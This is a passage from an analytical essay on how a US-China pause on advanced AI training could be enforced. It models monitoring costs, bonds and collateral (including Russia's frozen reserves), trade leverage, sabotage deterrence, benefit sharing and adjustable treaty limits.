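Gan treats monitoring as an expense. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider that expense negligible compared with the costs of arming and war. In their model, the drawback of monitoring is that it can expose a state's weaknesses. An inspection that confirms a base holds no banned weapons may also show the inspecting state how to attack it. A state must therefore be open enough for its rival to detect cheating, but not so open that the rival would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. If no level of openness meets both requirements, no agreement is possible.

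Coe and Vaynman reach a very different conclusion from Gan's when this conflict between transparency and security is absent. An agreement is always possible in that case, no matter how fast a state could arm or how slowly its rival would respond. If monitoring is good enough, cheating works no better than arming openly without an agreement, so the victim's slow response is no reason to refuse an agreement. Both sides also save the cost of an arms race.

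Gan's dates therefore depend on monitoring being expensive. In month 18, monitoring uses up 1.46 of the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating. Inspectors and sensors would probably cost a much smaller fraction of what a pause is worth to either country. But limiting exposure would have a similar effect to limiting spending. If monitoring were free but anything above 0.045 findings a month would reveal too much, restraint would fail once the window fell below 8.5 months, shortly after month 12.

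Coe and Vaynman support their theory with cases from three periods:

- Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The office responsible for hiding the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide.
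- Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were.
- During the Cold War, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then decided that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded with narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

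The documents show that officials in very different settings worried about exposure. They are weaker evidence that this worry decided each outcome, because hostile governments had other reasons to refuse agreements.

AI may be particularly difficult to monitor. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses of AI look nearly identical and occur throughout the economy and the armed forces. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to algorithms, training data and deployment plans, which neither side could safely reveal. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces.

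This objection is strongest against a ban on military AI. Under a pause on all advanced training, inspectors would not need to separate military from civilian systems, but they would still have to distinguish forbidden training from the permitted use of existing models. Koopmanschap and Barten describe ways to do this that might reveal less than full access to code would, such as measuring a data center's power use and network traffic or rerunning a sample of its declared work. If doubts remain, the operator can switch the chips off and inspectors can check that they stay off. Like the missile sensor, these methods are meant to let inspectors settle one narrow question.

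Searching for undeclared sites would be more intrusive, because a state could hide chips in a military base or an intelligence agency's buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research (2026)* lists 28 ways to check limits on research, some of which target covert projects, and includes the loss of privacy among their drawbacks. A neutral inspectorate could limit its reports to whether a country was complying, but both governments would have to trust it not to leak, and the CIA's use of UN weapons inspection teams to spy on Iraq is a discouraging precedent.

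Better technology may not solve this problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying (2021)* warns that small satellites and AI can make an agreement easier to verify but also make espionage more effective. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring extends restraint by more than a year. In practice, restraint would last longer only if the cheaper methods did not also expose more of what each country wants to hide.

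## Bonds, collateral and interdependence as penalties

Monitoring deters a government only if being caught cheating brings a large enough penalty. In the earlier all-or-nothing example, that penalty is the loss of future cooperation, which stays at 9 while the temptation grows by 20% a round, so restraint fails in round 13. Two governments could raise the penalty by each posting a bond, something valuable that a government forfeits if it races.

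### How large the bond must be

Let B_t be the bond in force in round t, in the same units as the payoffs. Restraint then holds if

G_t ≤ future loss + B_t.

In the example, the bond must therefore be at least 1.2^t − 9. If monitors catch cheating only half the time, a cheater expects to lose half the bond and half the value of future cooperation. The condition becomes G_t ≤ ½(9 + B_t), and the minimum bond rises to 2 × 1.2^t − 9.

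| Round | Temptation | Bond if monitors always catch a cheat | Bond if they catch it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.3 | None | None |
| 10 | 6.2 | None | 3.4 |
| 13 | 10.7 | 1.7 | 12.4 |
| 16 | 18.5 | 9.5 | 28.0 |
| 20 | 38.3 | 29.3 | 67.7 |
| 25 | 95.4 | 86.4 | 181.8 |

A bond of fixed size only delays the failure. Restraint fails in round 13 without a bond, round 17 with a bond of 10, round 26 with a bond of 100, and round 38 with a bond of 1,000. Each of these tenfold increases delays failure by another nine to twelve rounds, which is two or three years if a round lasts three months.

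A bond that rises on schedule can keep up with the temptation to cheat, but only if both governments expect the whole schedule to be followed. The bond of 1.7 in round 13 is enough only because a government that cheats would also lose 9 in future cooperation, and that cooperation depends on the later bonds. Suppose both governments expect the bond to stop rising after round 20. They will race in round 21, so a government that cheats in round 20 would lose only its bond of 29.3, which is less than the temptation of 38.3. Both will therefore race in round 20 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 0.

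A larger bond avoids this problem. If each government posts the full value of the temptation to cheat, 10.7 in round 13 and 38.3 in round 20, the bond deters cheating whatever governments expect in later rounds. A fixed bond of 38.3 would secure restraint through round 20 even if everyone knew that restraint would fail afterwards.

### Hostages and deposits

Economists have studied bonds of this kind as hostages. Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) examines how hostages can prevent opportunism between firms whose contracts cannot cover everything that might happen. It distinguishes credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, from credible threats, which are unilateral attempts to preempt an advantage. By these definitions, an AI bond is a commitment, while a plan to sabotage a rival's data centers is a threat.

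A good hostage is worth a lot to the side that gives it and little to the side that holds it. Williamson advised a king who loves two daughters equally to hand over the plainer one, because her captor is less likely to want to keep her. Money is a poor hostage because the holder values it as much as the giver does. An agreement could reduce the holder's temptation to keep the money by requiring it to destroy any forfeited sum or pass it to a third party.

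The holder must also be willing to carry out the threat. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* tells the story of William Marshal, whom King Stephen of England held as a boy in 1152 to guarantee his father's promise. The father broke it, remarking that he could make better sons, and Stephen could not bring himself to kill the boy.

A neutral party holding collateral has less reason to keep it after compliance or return it after a breach. Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, design a deposit scheme for goods such as clean air, which people enjoy whether or not they help pay for them. Each player first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If everyone pays, the players choose their contributions, and the institution refunds only those who contribute their full share. If anyone refuses to pay, the institution refunds every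 deposit and the players continue without the scheme.

Suppose each unit of contribution costs a player a and brings every player b, where b is less than a. A player that contributes nothing instead of its full share, c, saves (a − b)c, so the deposit must exceed that amount to deter it. With two players, a = 1, b = 0.6 and c = 10, the saving is 4 whatever the other player does. A deposit of 5 makes contributing the better choice, and both players end up 2 better off than if neither had contributed. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, any deposit above 2 has the same effect, even if the governments play only once and don't care about the future.

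In an earlier version, *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007), Gerber and Wichardt prove that paying the deposit and then contributing in full is a perfect equilibrium. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody pays the deposit because nobody expects the others to. This second equilibrium should be fairly easy to avoid, since a player that pays when others refuse gets its money back, less any administrative fee.

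For AI, the scheme also discourages surprise breakouts. If monitors would detect a race, a government that plans to race in the coming round must either post the bond and lose it, or withdraw openly by refusing to post it, which alerts its rival.

The main limit is the players' budgets. In the two-player example, each player needs at least 14 to cover a contribution of 10 and a deposit of 4. Gerber and Wichardt suggest tackling ambitious goals in steps, with the institution returning each deposit in time for the next step. But if the temptation grows by 20% a round and the deposit has to match it, the returned money covers only five sixths of the next deposit.

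Deposits put the burden of proof on the country that makes them, so the institution holding them needs little power to investigate. This works better for climate agreements, where a country has to show that it has lowered its emissions, than for AI agreements, where it has to show that it has no secret project.

### Russia's frozen reserves

Russia's frozen foreign reserves are a useful test of these ideas, although Russia did not post them as a bond. Western governments blocked about €290 billion in Russian funds after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to *The Euroclear Saga* (Balliauw, 2026). Most of the money was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that settles securities trades and holds securities for clients. Euroclear reported €195 billion in sanctioned Russian assets on its bank's balance sheet in its *Results for the year ending 31 December 2025* (2026).

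The money Russia held abroad did not deter it from invading Ukraine. Balliauw thinks Russia expected a short war and a weak Western response, which would explain why it left so much abroad. If he is right, the case is poor evidence against bonds, because a penalty that a government does not expect cannot deter it. An AI agreement would have to announce the penalty in advance.

Western governments froze the money within days but have found it much harder to take. In September 2025 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, proposed using €140 billion of it for an interest-free loan to Ukraine. Under the European Commission's version, Ukraine would repay the loan only after Russia had paid reparations. Belgium feared that Russia would sue for hundreds of billions of euros, possibly through arbitration under a 1989 investment treaty, and demanded unlimited guarantees from the other EU members. Italy's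 prime minister could not have won her parliament's approval for such a guarantee, and France also opposed the plan. In December 2025 the EU's leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead.

European governments were still tempted to use Russian assets to fund Ukraine, because they were short of money for it and many of them saw the assets as a free source. Euronews' *Once again, the EU grapples with thorny questions about Russian assets* (2026) reported in August that the idea was under discussion again. *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (Eyal, 2026) reports that it was still in dispute in November, when a summit failed to agree on a further €45 billion loan. A government or bank holding an American or Chinese bond could face similar pressure for reasons unrelated to AI.

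The EU held back largely because it did not want to be seen as an unsafe place to keep money. Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, called clients' worries about their own assets "a real risk" that the company discussed almost every week, according to Semafor's *Euroclear CEO*. A custodian with a reputation to protect is therefore less likely to seize a bond without cause, but it may also hesitate after a breach. A rule signed by both depositors in advance would help, because the custodian would then be carrying out its contract.

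As a penalty short of confiscation, the EU takes most of the profit that Euroclear earns by investing the blocked cash. By early 2026, Euroclear had contributed about €5 billion to a fund for Ukraine. A freeze also preserves some leverage, since the owner can still hope to recover the money by changing its behavior. An AI agreement could likewise suspend a cheat's access to its bond before taking the bond permanently.

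No court that both sides accept has ruled on the frozen Russian assets. Until December 2025, all 27 EU members had to agree every six months to renew the freeze, so a single veto could have released the money. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) replaced this with an indefinite ban on transfers. According to Kreilinger's *Article 122 TFEU* (2025), the EU can lift the ban by majority vote once Russia has ended the war, paid reparations and stopped posing a serious threat to the European economy. The first yearly review is due by 31 December 2026. The EU changed the terms almost four years after the freeze began, and it decides for itself whether Russia has met them.

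The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026) reports that Russia sued Euroclear in Moscow, where a court ordered it to pay more than $250 billion in damages, and that Euroclear sued in Belgium to block the ruling. The United States and China would need to agree on a judge before either posted a bond, and neither could let the other's courts decide.

Finding a neutral holder for the collateral would be difficult. Gerber and Wichardt mention the World Bank, but the United States is its largest shareholder. Even Switzerland, which is traditionally neutral, joined the sanctions on Russia's central bank. The United States and China could instead hold each other's assets. China already owns hundreds of billions of dollars of American government debt, but the United States has nothing comparable in China.

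### Whether any sum could match a decisive advantage

The bonds in the example soon exceed any assets that governments have held abroad. If one unit of payoff is worth €100 billion, each government must post €170 billion in round 13, slightly less than the Russian assets at Euroclear. In round 20, each must post €2.9 trillion, ten times the total Russian assets that Western governments froze in 2022.

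A race that might end the game would require a far larger bond. In the earlier model of retaliation, the temptation is 2, the future loss is 18 and a decisive win brings an extra prize of 1,000. If a cheat has an even chance of winning decisively and escaping retaliation, a bond that the winner cannot recover must be at least 493, or almost 250 rounds of the cooperation surplus. The bond would have to be at least 986 if a decisive winner could force the holder to return it.

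Money may also matter less to a government that expects AI to make it dominant. Bonds therefore seem better at deterring limited violations, such as modestly exceeding a cap on computing power, than at deterring a bid for supremacy.

### Trade as collateral that nobody posts

Trade already exposes China and the United States to losses, even without an agreement. China depends on foreign companies for the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. The United States depends on China for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, weapons and electronics. China refines around nine tenths of the world's supply.

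Cutting off a cheater's chips or chipmaking tools has an advantage over a fine, because it slows the cheater's AI program as well as costing it money. The cutoff therefore reduces the temptation to cheat while increasing the penalty.

Both governments used this leverage in 2025. In April, Washington blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls, and China began requiring licenses for exports of seven rare earths. In October, China announced much broader controls and President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, before the two sides suspended their latest measures.

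These threats were credible, but they concerned trade and technology disputes rather than a breach of an AI agreement. Governments that use the same collateral in every dispute have less of it left to enforce any one agreement. For instance, Washington cannot deter China from breaking a pause by threatening to withhold chips it already refuses to sell.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the trade a state expects affects its behavior more than the trade it has now. A dependent state that expects trade to continue has a reason to keep the peace. If it expects to lose that trade, dependence can make it more willing to fight while it still can. A well-known case is Japan, which decided to go to war in 1941 after the United States cut off its oil.

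Copeland's point fits the incentive condition. If trade is worth K to a government in the current round and changes by a factor s each round, a cheat that loses all later trade loses

K · δs/(1 − δs).

The next table adds this loss to the running example, with δ = 0.9 and trade worth 1 in round 0. It assumes the governments do not foresee the failure.

| Expected change in trade per round | Trade lost by cheating in round 0 | First round in which restraint fails |
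|---|---|---|
| No trade to begin with | 0 | 13 |
| Shrinks by 10% | 4.3 | 13 |
| Stays the same | 9.0 | 16 |
| Grows by 5% | 17.2 | 23 |

Trade that shrinks by 10% a round does not delay the failure, even though losing it initially adds almost half as much to the penalty as losing cooperation does. By round 13, the remaining trade is worth only 1.1 to a would-be cheat.

Recent arrangements between the United States and China offer little assurance about future trade. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders have set up a Board of Trade and a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs. But they had extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027, and AI chips and export controls were still in dispute at their November meeting. If each government expects trade in strategic goods to depend on the next summit, it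 will give little weight to losing that trade years from now.

Efforts to become self-sufficient reduce the penalty further. In July 2025 Washington allowed H20 sales again, but Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip and promoted domestic alternatives. Also in July, the US Defense Department agreed to buy a large stake in MP Materials, an American rare earths producer.

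As AI becomes more valuable, a sudden cutoff of supplies does more harm at first, because each missing chip would have done more valuable work. But AI's growing value also justifies spending more on domestic factories, mines and stockpiles, which make a later cutoff less harmful. This kind of collateral may therefore be strongest in the early years of an agreement and weakest when the temptation to cheat is greatest. The most advanced chipmaking tools may be an exception, since they are very hard to copy. A government that plans to cheat can also stockpile what it needs first, although large purchases might reveal its plan.

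### Sabotage as a penalty that grows with the stakes

An attack on the forbidden project could keep pace with growing stakes better than penalties in money or trade, because a successful attack destroys the prize and the penalty therefore grows with the prize's value. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced mutual assured AI malfunction, in which the threat of sabotage deters bids for AI dominance.

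Let s be the chance that a rival sabotages the project in time. Suppose that success wipes out the temptation and also destroys chips and data centers worth d times as much. Restraint then holds if

G_t ≤ future loss + s(1 + d)G_t.

If s(1 + d) is at least 1, this is true however large the temptation becomes. With d = 0.5, s must be at least two thirds. For s to be that high, the rival has to be likely enough to notice the project in time, decide to attack and succeed. If each of these has an 80% chance, s is only 51%, and restraint fails in round 21, eight rounds later than without the threat.

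The hardest part of deterring a rival's AI project may be noticing it in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas AI deterrence relies on acting before a rival succeeds. A nuclear attack would be obvious, but a government deciding whether to sabotage an AI project has to judge how close the project is to a dangerous capability, and it could strike too late.

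Other critics worry about escalation. The LessWrong essay *Superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom* notes that the proposed measures range from espionage and blackmail to attacks on power plants and threats against assets unrelated to AI. It compares the result to a "hot war" and criticizes Hendrycks and colleagues for rejecting a moratorium as unrealistic while treating this conflict as the default.

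Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, threats of sabotage will arise anyway, and governments can only choose whether to make them more stable. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter lists ways to do so, including clear rules for escalation, greater transparency about AI infrastructure and data centers built far from cities.

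The reply is more convincing when the stakes are very high than when they are moderate. Suppose that an attack has an 80% chance of success and a 5% chance of starting a war in which the attacker would lose 1,000. The expected loss from war is 50, so an attack is worthwhile only if it would prevent harm of at least 62.5. If the victim's harm equals the cheat's gain, it doesn't reach that level until round 23. The loss of future cooperation stops deterring cheating in round 13, so the governments would need another penalty for rounds 13 to 22. A bond could serve as that penalty, but it would have to reach 46 by round 22.

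The problem of the greedy hostage holder is more dangerous with sabotage. A government might attack a rival's permitted projects simply to gain a lead, and that lead becomes more valuable as AI does. Growing stakes make a threat of sabotage believable, but they also make it harder for a government to trust that complying will keep its own data centers safe.

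## Benefits of cooperation that grow with AI's value

Two governments can also deter cheating by making an agreement that benefits both of them in every round. A government that cheats then loses the later benefits, and neither side has to hand over collateral first.

### What a benefit has to do

Let M_t be what each government gains from such a benefit in round t, on top of the ordinary cooperation surplus. Let f be the share of later benefits that a cheat would lose. Restraint then holds if

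G_t ≤ lost surplus + f · (δM_(t+1) + δ²M_(t+2) + …).

The benefit of cooperation has to grow about as fast as the temptation to cheat, stop when a party cheats, and be impossible to obtain by racing. If a party that cheats can keep the benefit, or get much the same thing from its own AI program, f is close to zero and even a large M does not deter cheating.

The next table shows why growth matters. As in the running example, the temptation starts at 1 and grows by 20% a round, while the ordinary surplus stays at 1. The table uses δ = 0.75, which makes the lost surplus 3, because with δ = 0.9 a benefit that grew by 20% a round would have an infinite discounted value. It assumes that a government that cheats loses all later benefits and that the governments do not foresee the failure.

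| Benefit per round | First round in which restraint fails |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Always 1 | 10 |
| Always 2 | 13 |
| Starts at 1, grows by 5% | 13 |
| Starts at 1, grows by 10% | 19 |
| Starts at 1, grows by 15% | 44 |
| Starts at 1, grows by 20% | Never |

A one-time increase in the benefit of cooperation only delays the failure of restraint. Even with a constant benefit of 100 a round, restraint would fail in round 32. If the benefit grows as fast as the temptation to cheat, its size matters much less. It is enough for the benefit to start at one ninth of the temptation, or two ninths if a player who cheats would lose only half of it. The players then foresee no later failure that could make restraint unravel in earlier rounds.

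### Matched safety research

Gan estimates one such benefit for the 36-month pause. In the main version of the model, the follower's safety research adds knowledge half as fast as the leader's. Gan then assumes that both countries commit to equal safety research, which inspectors verify along with the pause. The simulated chance of catastrophe with a completed pause falls by 32%, from 2.3% to 1.6%.

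In the game between the two governments, mutual cooperation carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. Gan cuts this by the same 32%, to 6.8%. The payoff from cooperation is then 0.932 × 3 − 0.2, or about 2.6.

| | Pause alone | With matched safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if both cooperate | 10% | 6.8% |
| Payoff from cooperation | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Temptation | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Cooperation surplus | 1.5 | 1.6 |
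| Critical window (months) | 6.89 | 5.44 |
| Last month in which restraint holds | 18.9 | 25.5 |

An extra 0.1 has this much effect because it both lowers the temptation to cheat, since a country that cheats now gives up a better outcome, and raises the surplus, so each country will pay for more monitoring. Restraint still lasts longer than before unless inspecting the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

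The 32% is illustrative, and other versions of the model give different figures. For a 12-month pause, the simulated cut is 22%, which would extend restraint only to about month 23. Matched research helps more when the less careful country causes most of the danger. In a version with slower AI progress, a completed pause leaves a 10.3% chance of catastrophe, of which 8.9 percentage points come from the follower. Matched research lowers the total to 1.5%, and restraint then lasts until month 31.7, when the danger of a breakout ends.

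A government cannot get this benefit by racing, because a catastrophe in either country harms both and building AI faster doesn't make a rival's systems safer. The benefit also grows with the stakes, since doubling the value of survival and control of AI doubles the value of each percentage point of risk removed. But the risk cannot fall below zero, and even a perfectly safe pause would have a critical window of 3.0 months. If computing power kept growing, the response window would eventually be shorter than that.

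The benefit is much less certain to stop when a party cheats. Gan assumes that matched research makes only the cooperative outcome safer, but a cheat would keep what it had learned, which would make racing safer and therefore more attractive. If the same knowledge also cut the risk by 32% when one or both countries advance, the payoff would rise from 3.2 to 3.5 for a successful breakout and from 1.0 to 1.4 for a mutual race. The critical window would rise to 12.6 months, longer than the response window at the start of the pause, so restraint would never hold. Safety measures that need continued cooperation, such as testing each other's systems, are therefore better for sustaining restraint than findings that either side could keep after cheating.

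### How other proposals compare

Most proposals for sharing AI's benefits were not designed to keep a rival from breaking a pause. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) focuses mainly on low- and middle-income countries. It distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to develop AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money AI earns.

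*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and prevent outsiders from obtaining dangerous systems or the means to build them. A member that broke the rules could lose access to chips and software. The table applies the three requirements to the main kinds of benefit.

| Benefit | Grows with AI's value? | Stops when a party cheats? | Impossible to get by racing? |
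|---|---|---|---|
| Access to AI services | Yes | Yes | Not for a country with good models |
| Share of AI revenue | Yes | Yes, if the payer can stop paying | Not for the winner of a race |
| Supply of advanced chips | Yes | New deliveries only | Only until the country can make them |
| Joint research on advanced AI | If the project keeps up | No, members keep what they learned | Partly |

Access to AI services is the easiest benefit to withdraw, because a provider that runs its models on its own computers can cut off a user at any time. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, expects access to useful applications to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. That is plausible for partners without a leading AI industry, but China is only months behind the United States, so American services would be worth little more to it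 than its own.

Revenue sharing can also lower the temptation directly, by making second place less bad. In RAND's one-round model, with x = 0.3 and c = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when first place is worth over 5 more than second. If first place is worth 12 and second place 2, the winner has to hand over 21% of its prize to bring the gap down to 5. If first place is worth 22 and second place is still worth 2, the winner has to hand over 34%. As the value of first place grows, the share needed approaches one half, so a smaller fixed percentage eventually isn't enough, even though the payments grow.

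The loser also has to believe that the winner will pay. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, AI companies would promise a share of any enormous profits before earning them. Companies may abandon such promises once they succeed. OpenAI began with a cap on its investors' returns, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investment. Governments have a poor record too, since only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target in 2023.

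Chips become more valuable as AI does, and a supplier can stop delivering them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only states with certified AI regulation be allowed to import advanced chips. But a state that cheats keeps the chips it already has. If the other members' computing power doubles every year, an expelled state's computing power relative to theirs halves in the first year, which is too slow to stop a breakout that takes a few months. O'Keefe warns that a recipient could leave and keep the computing power and model weights shared with it, and that the plan would be much weaker if China built its own chips and stayed outside.

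Joint research does the most to align the parties' interests. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single treaty-based project that would distribute the benefits of AI among its members. Others call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that development may be easier to keep safe and secure in one institution than in many. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) adds, more speculatively, that legitimate access to powerful AI through a joint body could reduce instability between competing states.

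The weakness is that scientists who go home take their knowledge with them. A slow project would also make racing look better by comparison. ITER, the international fusion project that brings rival powers together, is nine years behind schedule, and private companies are on course to overtake it, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

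### The nuclear bargain

The closest precedent for trading technology for restraint is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, Article IV gives all parties the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy.

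The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires states to exercise their right to nuclear energy in line with its ban on spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* concludes that a state has a claim to the benefits only while it meets its non-proliferation obligations, and that suppliers must not help anyone build a bomb. How far the right extends is still contested (Arms Control Association, *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy: A Disputed Matter*). The question is difficult because the same enrichment plant can make fuel for a reactor or material for a weapon.

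Nearly every state has joined the treaty, and only nine have nuclear weapons, fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. It is hard to tell how much of this the exchange of technology explains, because many members never wanted a bomb and others relied on an ally's protection.

Civilian aid failed to prevent nuclear tests by India and North Korea. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, carried out its first test in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea had joined, and in 1994 the United States promised it two power reactors and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year in return for freezing its plutonium program. The oil shipments stopped in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then restarted its reactor, announced its withdrawal from the treaty and tested a bomb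 in 2006. The oil was easy to cut off, but losing it did not outweigh whatever North Korea expected to gain from a weapon.

The treaty is also a bargain between unequal states. Dennis and colleagues note that the lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear powers has become increasingly contentious. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept the lesser position in an AI agreement. Bucknall and colleagues describe an episode that may be a better model for rivals. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and they made an accidental war less likely without making Soviet weapons more powerful.

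### When a benefit strengthens the rival

The main difficulty with sharing AI is that a benefit large enough to keep a rival restrained may also help it race. With δ = 0.75, a benefit that starts at a fifth of the temptation and grows with it at 20% a round sustains restraint indefinitely. If the benefit also speeds up the recipient's AI program, so that the recipient's temptation grows by 25% a round, restraint fails in round 17.

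Sharing computing power would probably have this effect. In one version of Gan's model, the follower's own research is about twice as fast as in the main example, which would take roughly four times as much computing power, but the follower learns less from the leader, so its initial speed is the same. Restraint still ends in month 8.0 instead of 18.9, because a program that relies on its own research slows down less as it catches up. A government that cares about relative gains would have a further reason to refuse to share.

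Safety knowledge is less dangerous to share, though some of it also makes AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a safety technique that also improves performance. They judge that rivals can most easily cooperate on common safety protocols and on methods for verifying claims about AI systems. Joint infrastructure and testing are riskier. Testers try to get the best performance from a model, and their techniques can be valuable in themselves. One of these, telling a model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks.

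Health applications also do relatively little to strengthen a rival. Dennis and colleagues expect narrow systems for health care, farming and public services to raise fewer concerns about military use than general-purpose AI. Sharing a new drug is safer than sharing the model that designed it, because the model might also help someone design a pathogen. Consumer services such as translation or tutoring add little to military power, as long as the recipient cannot use the output to train its own models.

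But the safest benefits also tend to be the weakest incentives to comply. Consumer services are already for sale, and a government that withheld a life-saving drug to punish a broken AI agreement would face outrage at home and abroad. If neither side would actually cut off a benefit, the threat of losing it won't deter cheating.

Researchers also disagree about whether sharing would calm a race or intensify it. Dennis and colleagues point out that a credible promise of benefits makes losing less damaging. In some models, however, sharing has the opposite effect, because shared technology can improve a lagging state's chance of winning enough that it joins a race it would otherwise have avoided. Both could be right, since sharing money narrows the gap between winning and losing, while sharing technology narrows the gap in capability. Dennis and colleagues also expect sharing to be most contentious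 when AI matters most strategically. If so, governments would be least willing to increase the benefits just when the temptation to defect had grown enough to require it.

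## Review dates, adjustable limits and escape clauses

Negotiators cannot know how fast the temptation to cheat will grow, so benefits and penalties that look large enough when two governments sign may soon be too small. An agreement can allow for this by adjusting its limits, expiring unless the parties renew it, ending a pause early, or letting a party suspend its obligations or leave.

### Limits that tighten and limits that loosen

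A fixed limit on computing power permits more capable AI each year, because better algorithms achieve more with the same computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until it can be made safe, faced this problem when it drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required. Runs above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

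Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows what would happen to the ban if algorithms kept improving at this rate.

| Years of progress | Limit that keeps capability constant | Time 16 H100s would need to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 24 months |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.7 months |
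| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |

After three years, an unmonitored cluster could do in a month what originally took two years. The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms. It has to allow for sudden jumps in efficiency too. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

Under the draft, a technical body tests new models and proposes changes to the limits. Its director can tighten them immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless an Executive Council approves it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto, so either country could restore the looser limit by vetoing the change. If the limit instead fell automatically each year unless both countries agreed to stop it, either country could keep it falling by withholding its agreement.

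Tightening the limits keeps the permitted systems from becoming more dangerous, but it does not make cheating less attractive. Loosening them does, and gradual loosening can satisfy the incentive condition for longer, but it allows more dangerous systems. At a review, the two governments could easily find that safety requires a lower limit and the incentive condition a higher one. They would then need a larger penalty for cheating or a larger benefit from restraint, which the power to adjust limits does not give them.

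### Why adjustment worked for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known example of a treaty with adjustable limits. Expert panels assess the science and the available technology at least every four years. The parties can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus first, but if that fails, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The adjustment binds every party about six months later, and national parliaments don't have to ratify it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

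The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of these chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

Compliance became cheaper as chemical companies developed substitutes, and companies that had invested in substitutes had a reason to want the old chemicals banned. In the incentive condition, this corresponds to a shrinking temptation to cheat. If the temptation starts at 15 in round 0 and falls by 10% a round, while the future loss from cheating stays at 9, the strict limit fails at first but holds from round 5 onwards. It therefore makes sense to start with a mild treaty and tighten it later.

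With AI, a secret violation becomes more valuable over time, so a strict limit that holds today may fail later. No substitute gives a government what it would gain from a lead in AI. The voting rule does not carry over well either. A majority can overrule a reluctant country in a treaty with many parties, but in an agreement between two countries, both must agree.

### Expiry and renegotiation

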